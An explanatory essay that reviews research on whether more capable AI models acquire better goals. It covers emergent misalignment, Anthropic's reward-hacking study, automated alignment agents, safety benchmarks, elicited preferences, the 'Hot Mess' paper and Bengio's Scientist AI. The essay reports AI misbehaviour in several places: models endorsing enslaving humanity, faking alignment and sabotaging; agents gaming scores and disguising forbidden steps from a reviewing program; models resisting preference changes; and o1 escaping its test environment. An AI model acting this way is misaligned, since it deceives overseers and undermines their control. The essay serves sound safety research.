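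| | Soares | Millidge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to moral questions as models improve | Get better | Get better |
| Conduct far from the training situations | Trained restrictions fail while skill carries over | Judgements of good and bad hold up better than skill |
| Most likely kind of failure | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal | A reasonable goal, pursued badly |

Since both expect models to get better at answering moral questions, such progress can't settle the dispute. Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count it as much evidence either way. He admits it is inconvenient that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late. But he says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could a system that passes some impressive threshold of ability without its alignment failing.

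The two men also imagine different conditions. Knowing what people want helps a system a great deal if they check each new step and it can ask them when it is unsure. But if the system works alone for a long time and keeps discovering new options, its motives have to persist through changes that nobody tested. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* treats this difference in supervision as a large part of the disagreement, and mostly takes the pessimistic side.

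### Bad code and hostile answers

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence about how far a change in conduct spreads. In a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model a little more training on selected examples. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

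On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model unexpectedly gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical views, it responded that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, they found it in several advanced models and suggested that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, though how it spreads remains unclear.

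The effect does not depend on code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had similar results in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests while giving hostile answers to open-ended questions.

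A very small change to the network can be enough. In some of these experiments, researchers used a single "rank-1 adapter", which changes a table of weights only by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, that means choosing 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Such a small change seems unlikely to replace most of what a model knows. The coding results also suggest that GPT-4o could still program, and its hostile answers were not gibberish. But none of this measures how much general knowledge survives. That would require comparing exam results from before and after the fine-tuning.

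These results are evidence against the idea that knowledge keeps conduct good. GPT-4o had presumably learned from a vast amount of text why people object to slavery and violence, but a little training on flawed code made it endorse them in some answers.

These results also count against the idea that developers can set each of a model's aims separately. The training examples were about code, but they also changed the model's answers about humanity. Its dispositions were connected, presumably because it had learned earlier from human writing, in which people who do one kind of harm often do others. If so, good behaviour might spread in the same way. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices, which is consistent with this.

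The connections are loose, however. About 80% of the answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a network's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Other researchers have investigated keeping the change narrow by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the task.

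Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples deliberately. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a less artificial case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users, faking good behaviour and attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

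One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other bad behaviour. The same act, with the same reward, affected the model's wider conduct differently depending on how the instructions described it. A model's knowledge of what an act means can therefore influence which motives it acquires from being rewarded for that act, but it does not ensure that those motives are good.

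### Ten failures and an automated repair team

If a little training can make a knowledgeable model worse, it might also improve one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model to write the training examples.

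The researchers scored each attempt on three to five tests of the problem. For each test b, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on the third scores 40%, compared with about 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero. The geometric mean therefore discourages methods that only teach a model to pass one test, much as the randomly placed coins discouraged running to the wall.

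The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every problem, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

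Chen and colleagues also tested the models on college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a score. The accepted methods therefore changed the models' behavior while largely preserving the knowledge the exams measured, though they could have damaged other abilities.

About 74% of the methods trained the target model on its own output. To reduce flattery, for example, the agents usually had the model produce honest answers and then trained it on them. The model could already give such answers, and training made them more common. This supports Millidge's and Carlsmith's hope that developers can build on what a model already understands.

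In a separate trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, a set of roughly 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison favours the automated method, because the agent was optimising for the same kind of test that produced these figures, and because full alignment training has to deal with more than ten problems.

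The comparison with human researchers also needs care. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 human participants had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

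The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden step so that the program reviewing their plans would miss it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

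Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the evidence more accurately. Agents can search for a fix when a quick test already exists, but some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written one. Chen and colleagues also note that fixing one failure can make another worse, so improving one behaviour doesn't always improve others.

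In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about AI agents doing research that people can't easily check. If the agents try hard to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Because the agents come from the same training, they may also share blind spots, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

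Soares could accept all the results of the August study, since he expects alignment scores to improve before a system becomes much more capable. The study doesn't test his prediction that the improvement will then fail. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the better behaviour lasts after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is one way developers make models more capable.

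## Whether more capable models pursue better goals

If broad knowledge tended to produce good goals, models that know more should behave better on average. Researchers can check this by ranking many models by general ability and by conduct, then measuring how well the two rankings agree. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that knowledge improves goals, because stronger models also differ from weaker ones in other ways that affect the comparison.

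### How a trend across models can mislead

Developers have good reason to put more alignment work into their strongest models, since more people rely on them and their mistakes cost more. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model's rate of misconduct depends on both its ability and its alignment training:

| | Little alignment training | Much alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 4% |
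| Stronger model | 15% | 6% |

With the same amount of alignment training, the stronger model behaves worse. But if the weaker model got little of this training and the stronger one got a lot, a researcher comparing the two will see misconduct fall from 10% to 6% and may attribute the drop to the stronger model's greater knowledge. A fairer test would compare models with similar knowledge but different alignment training. The two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 in the August 2026 study of automated alignment research come close to this, and the one with full alignment training scored far better.

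Stronger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of the cases they take to be ordinary work and 2% of the cases they recognise as tests. If the weaker model recognises one test in ten, researchers will measure a misconduct rate of 18.2%. If the stronger one recognises eight in ten, they will measure 5.6%. The stronger model's measured rate will be less than a third of the weaker one's, although the two behave the same in ordinary work.

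Counting actual harm instead of test results creates another problem, because a stronger model can do more damage with the same disposition. Suppose a weak model deletes something it shouldn't once in 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $100 to fix. A stronger model does this once in 10,000 tasks, but its owner has given it control of the company's servers, so each mistake costs $20,000. The stronger model makes the mistake a tenth as often, but the average cost per task is $2 instead of 10 cents.

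*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that more capable systems will pose more risk even if their goals stay the same, because they will get more work and more freedom and will be better at gaining power or escaping control. It also argues that their goals may get worse, because stronger systems may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, and because developers may rely more on long reinforcement learning. Either change could make it easier for a system to work against its developers without their noticing.

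The essay's estimates combine all these effects. For AI systems that make AI research three times as productive, the essay rates the danger without special precautions as equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold gain and 25% for systems that can do the research without people. The essay calls these guesses very uncertain, and they don't show how much of the increase comes from worse goals.

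### Which safety scores rise with ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety tests follow general ability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differ most. This sum, which they call the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

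For each safety test, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. This measure uses only the models' rank order, and ranges from 100% if the two orders are identical to −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They reversed the scoring of safety tests where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
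|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong in everyday cases | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
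| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Scores on the ETHICS test were about as closely tied to general ability as scores on these two mathematics exams are to each other, so the test mostly measured how much the models knew.

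The results on ETHICS and sycophancy bear most directly on goals. Stronger models were better at recognising what people call wrong, but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure ability, while tests of a model's tendencies may not. They caution against assuming either about a new test without calculating its correlation with ability.

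Ren and colleagues repeated the sycophancy analysis on base models, which have had no post-training, and found a correlation of −65.6%, so extra alignment work on the stronger models doesn't easily explain the result. A possible explanation is that stronger base models are better at predicting how a conversation will continue, and people in conversation often agree with each other.

The WMDP test gives higher scores to models that know less, so a model that learns more biology will usually score worse, whatever its goals. The result is therefore not evidence about goals, but it illustrates how a system can become more dangerous without any change in them.

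Some of the other correlations need careful interpretation too. A rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences are, and MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models. Many of the 26 models also came from the same few families, so they are not 26 independent pieces of evidence.

The results are also dated. The most capable models in the study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than today's best, and developers have since changed their training methods. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating such measurements as methods change, because a new method can strengthen or break the link between a safety score and ability.

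"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined largely track a model's general ability. A developer can therefore train a larger model, get better scores on such tests and present them as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The scores may be accurate, since a model that knows more does avoid more misconceptions, but this is weak evidence that it has better goals.

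### Preferences that grow more consistent and more alike

A more direct approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The model had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to express indifference. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

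They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the fall in poverty had an average utility of 2 and the kayak 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 93% of the time. When a utility function fitted to some of the choices also predicts the rest, the preferences are consistent.

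More capable models had more consistent preferences. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers could also estimate utilities from activity inside the networks, more accurately in larger models.

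More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping texts, but didn't test that explanation. Similar feedback in post-training could have the same effect.

Some of the similarity may come from the measurement. Suppose two models have identical underlying preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise. The correlation between their measured utilities will then be 0.5, compared with 0.9 if noise makes up a tenth. Stronger models answer more consistently, so they could seem to converge even if their preferences had been the same all along.

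A model's preferences can be consistent without being good. The researchers calculated how many lives in one group GPT-4o would trade for one life in another. It valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians'. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly whether it values one country's people more than another's, the model may answer no.

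Other preferences also changed with ability, some for the better. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, although there were a few exceptions. Models moderately liked gaining power without force, and this showed no trend with ability. However, more capable models were less willing to have their preferences changed. To measure this, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether the model disliked larger reversals more.

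This fits the argument about Gandhi's pill, since an agent with settled preferences has a reason to keep them. Noise could again explain part of the trend, because a model with erratic preferences would not consistently dislike larger reversals more. Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show that current models actively resist change.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. Training raised the share of held-out cases in which the small model's preferences matched the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training also penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities. If that worked, the model's stated preferences changed while its knowledge stayed much the same.

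### What a forced choice reveals

One objection to the figures about lives was that GPT-4o had no option to rate the lives as equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when that was added as a fifth point.

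GPT-4o was not unusual in this respect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A study that forces every model to choose can therefore make an indifferent model appear to have preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models forced to choose between two outcomes often pick "A" whichever outcome comes first, and they interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. A model that was indifferent between two countries should come out near 50–50, but GPT-4o did not. They also found similar preferences in GPT-4o when they translated the questions into six other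 languages, changed the wording or added pages of computer code. But all these versions still forced a choice, so they show that the pattern is stable but not how much it would affect the model's answers if it had another option.

GPT-4o's neutral answers may mean that it has only a slight preference between lives. It may also have a strong preference that it doesn't state, because its developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Its choices are evidence of some regularity in the model, but researchers have to test whether that regularity affects anything the model does to find out whether it works like a goal.

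Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and first confirmed that the models' forced choices were consistent. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted about 94% of the others. Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model writing tasks framed as competitions and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome in its top third in one version of the prompt and in its bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

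The models did not write reliably better for the outcomes they preferred, though they should have if they cared about those outcomes. Excluding ties, the version with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could write better when something prompted them to. Zhou and Ackerman tried three other changes to the prompt, and each of them made a difference:

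| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Promising a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund a harmful cause instead of promising nothing | 40.5% |

So the judges could detect better work, and the models had room to improve.

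The result resembles the knowing-doing gap, but here the gap is between preferences and actions rather than beliefs and actions. It is a good reason not to treat a ranking from forced choices as a list of a model's goals. It doesn't show that the models have no goals, because in three of the four sets of outcomes, both promises saved lives and differed only in which people or animals they saved. A doctor who would rather treat children than adults may still work equally hard for both. The drop in quality for harmful causes also suggests that some of the values models learn in training affect their work.

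These findings weaken the claim that more capable models are developing goals of their own, but they don't support the claim that models' goals improve with ability. More capable models gave more consistent answers, but most people would find some of those answers objectionable.

### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

A model that often does the wrong thing may be pursuing a bad goal, or it may just be unreliable. To tell these apart, researchers can give it the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. For example, a cashier who gives every customer £3 too little seems to be stealing, but one who is equally likely to give £3 too much or too little does not, even though both are off by £3 each time.

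Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the varying part variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the standard formula

error = bias² + variance

and defined error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The first cashier's errors are all bias, so their error-incoherence is 0. The second cashier's errors average out to nothing, so theirs is 1.

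The measure describes the mix of errors and not their number, which makes it easy to misread. Take two imaginary models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Model B has a fifth of Model A's total error, and less of each kind. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is so much smaller. Someone told that B was "more incoherent" would probably think it was the worse model.

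Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, mostly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

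The most robust finding was that errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because the difference could come from the questions as much as from the models. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two answers, while a long one can reach many.

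Setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. When the researchers combined o4-mini's answers to the science questions, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. A model that acts in the world usually can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

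The results for size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were equally consistent or less so, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

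Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the hot mess

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes this prediction and the paper's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused and ineffective. Under the paper's definition, a model that very rarely makes errors counts as highly incoherent if those errors vary, while a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The critique questions whether "incoherence" in this sense is reassuring in a very powerful model.

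It also says that the paper overstated its results on model size. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In the experiment with small networks, the smaller ones missed the lowest point because they lacked skill. Their consistent errors were not evidence of a bad aim, so the finding that larger networks had less bias is little evidence about whether larger models have better aims.

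According to one reply to the critique, variation can be part of good play. In rock paper scissors, a player who always picks rock is easy to beat, so the best strategy is to choose at random. A measure that treats all variation as noise would make the best player look incoherent. According to another reply, the main result is unsurprising because harder tasks cause more mistakes, and there is no reason to expect bad aims to become more common at the same rate. The share of errors that come from mistakes should therefore rise.

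The researchers accepted some of this criticism. In a reply written on their behalf, they agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for their measure. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially that of superintelligent systems. The revised paper and blog post use the term "error-incoherence", and the blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The critique's writer also withdrew the claim that models became more coherent with size in almost every experiment, after a commenter pointed out the exceptions.

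The same commenter gave the best defence of the research, connecting it to the dispute over whether ability generalises further than alignment. If Soares is right, a capable system should fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did, whereas Millidge's view implies more varied failures, caused by imperfect skill. By the commenter's reasoning, a high share of erratic errors is evidence against Soares's view, though perhaps only weak evidence.

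The critic replied that a deceptive system would look friendly and erratic while researchers were measuring it. This is again the problem of a system recognizing that it is being tested, and the study cannot rule it out. The models of 2025 may not have been capable of this deception, but the prediction is about much more capable ones.

The evidence is also limited to tasks with a definite target, such as exam questions and software tests, because bias has to be measured against a correct answer. The researchers could not measure it in open-ended conduct, where hidden goals would matter most. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection in its own words, its response differed on nearly every attempt. That suggests it had no fixed policy on the matter, but there was no correct answer from which to calculate a bias.

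Hägele and colleagues also point out that bias has two sources. A model may differ consistently from what its training rewarded, or the training may have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. More ability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it does not reduce the second. The researchers believe their tasks had little of the second kind.

Suppose a badly chosen reward leaves a squared bias of 0.01 that no increase in ability can remove, and there is no other bias. When the variance is 0.09, error-incoherence is 0.9 and the failures look like accidents. As the model improves, error-incoherence drops to 0.5 at a variance of 0.01 and to about 0.09 at a variance of 0.001. By then, nearly all the remaining error comes from the model consistently pursuing the wrong reward. A researcher who studied only the early models would have wrongly expected the later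 failures to look like accidents too.

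## Knowledge in systems built to have no goals

One way to avoid training a system to pursue the wrong goal is to build it without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would not favour one future over another. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI.

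### How a Scientist AI would work

The design has two parts. The first is a world model that generates theories of what causes what and gives each a probability. Theories gain weight by fitting the data and lose it by being long, roughly as AIXI's environments do. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is by averaging over the theories T:

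P(Y | X) = Σₜ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T).

Suppose there are two theories about a patient's rash: an infection (60% likely) and an allergy to her medicine (40% likely). Another dose would have a 1% chance of seriously harming her if she has an infection and a 50% chance if she has an allergy. Averaged over both theories, the risk is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 21%. A system that used only the likelier theory would put the risk at 1%. Nobody can list every theory of the world, so a neural network would be trained to approximate the average, partly on cases simulated from the world model.

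A language model learns to continue what people write, including lies and pleas to stay alive. The Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as an event to explain, and "X is true" as one possible cause. It could then predict what a con artist would do next without having learned to imitate one.

Bengio and colleagues think an agent must have intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and leave out the goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs by fitting the data has no preference, but it gets one if its designers penalize mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes.

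They give several reasons to expect no goals to appear during training:

- Training compares the system's answers with a fixed set of data, so changing the world could not improve its score.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.
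- A theory with a hidden agenda would be longer. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely at the start.

The argument from length seems the weakest. A theory that predicts people well must already describe how they plan, so adding a hidden planner might take few extra bits. A real network would also merely approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors could leave it some of the freedom that a perfect solution rules out. Bengio and colleagues accept that both problems need more research.

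### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero (2025) in June 2025 to develop the idea, and in August it received a Gates Foundation grant for safety tests and algorithms. Its research list includes a non-technical overview of the Scientist AI and an experiment on existing language models. In that experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to detect that it is in training.

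LawZero's main result is a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward or select a version of the system because of what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better in use. They can add what happened to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

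Their theorem concerns harms that need many coordinated wrong answers, such as helping a system escape human oversight. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random predictors with about the same training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

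Skilful predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The theorem allows for this by comparing only predictors with similar errors, so the result depends heavily on C. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in the training points towards harm, but they don't prove it. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a low estimate of R, but finding none would not confirm it.

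The safety case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. It also includes no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training text, and no test of whether current training methods meet the design's requirements.

### Why people might prefer agents

The proposal revives an older dispute about tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that even very advanced AI could work this way.

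Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process. The person may also become the weakest part of the process. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 players were increasingly losing through human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

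Bengio thinks people can have AI's benefits without building agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. He thinks AI can speed up science without acting on its own. But developers are building agents for science too. In March 2026, *Nature* published research on The AI Scientist, which is unrelated to Bengio's similarly named system. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes how it takes a project from the first idea to a finished paper. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes other systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones. Gwern seems to have been right that people would build agents. This argument shows that people will add goals to knowledgeable systems, but it doesn't show that knowledge produces goals.

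Gwern's second argument comes closer to linking knowledge with having goals. He thinks agents will also know more, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest harmful dose among 1,000. She needs about ten tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, but usually several hundred if she picks doses at random. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

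Bengio and colleagues answer that a system with a good model of the world can generate its own practice cases, as AlphaGo could because it had the rules of Go. This explains where the extra data came from, but AlphaGo also learned from winning and losing, which gave it a goal within the game. Gwern counts many internal choices as actions, such as which part of a picture to examine closely, but a system can make those choices without preferences about the outside world. He also points out that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. That is a reason to want an agent, but it doesn't settle whether a tool would become one.

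*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, developers can't train a system on hard tasks and still count on getting a passive tool. But OpenAI trained o1 partly by rewarding results, which LawZero's training rules forbid. The example therefore suggests that training for success brings goals, but it provides little evidence about training for prediction alone.

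### Choosing what to find out

A scientist with limited time has to decide which questions are worth asking, and that requires some ranking of them. Bengio and colleagues propose ranking experiments by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories:

gain = H(T) − Σₒ P(o) × H(T | o).

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the sum averages the uncertainty that remains after each possible result o. Two equally likely theories of a disease leave one bit of uncertainty. If an experiment has a 90% chance of favouring the true theory, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. But counting the grains of sand on Boracay to find out whether the number is odd or even would gain a full bit.

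So a system that ranked all questions by how many bits of information they would yield might well choose the one about sand. To prefer the one about the disease, it needs some view of what matters, because facts about diseases and sand don't determine which is more worth knowing. As with Good's theorem, the value of information depends on somebody's utilities.

In the 2025 proposal, people supply this ranking by choosing the field of research and deciding whether to run the suggested experiments. Human priorities also enter through training, because the safety case requires developers to give enough weight to questions about harm. This weighting affects what the system predicts accurately, but it need not make the system prefer any outcome.

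The danger increases if a system chooses and runs a long series of experiments to learn as much as it can. Learning is then its goal, and more laboratories and computing power would help it learn more. It might also tamper with its instruments to make a result look more informative. Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system plan as if its own computations lay outside the world it describes.

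This objection comes closest to showing that knowledge brings goals with it. A system can have knowledge without having a preference, but seeking more knowledge efficiently requires one. People can supply that preference themselves only if they keep choosing the questions, which makes the process slower than the one Gwern describes.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the world as soon as someone reads it. Suppose a respected AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 98%.

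The system could correctly publish a forecast of 10%, because customers would then stay calm, or 98%, because they would then panic. No other forecast would be correct. Perfect knowledge of the bank and its customers doesn't determine which of the two to publish, though the bank's survival may depend on the choice.

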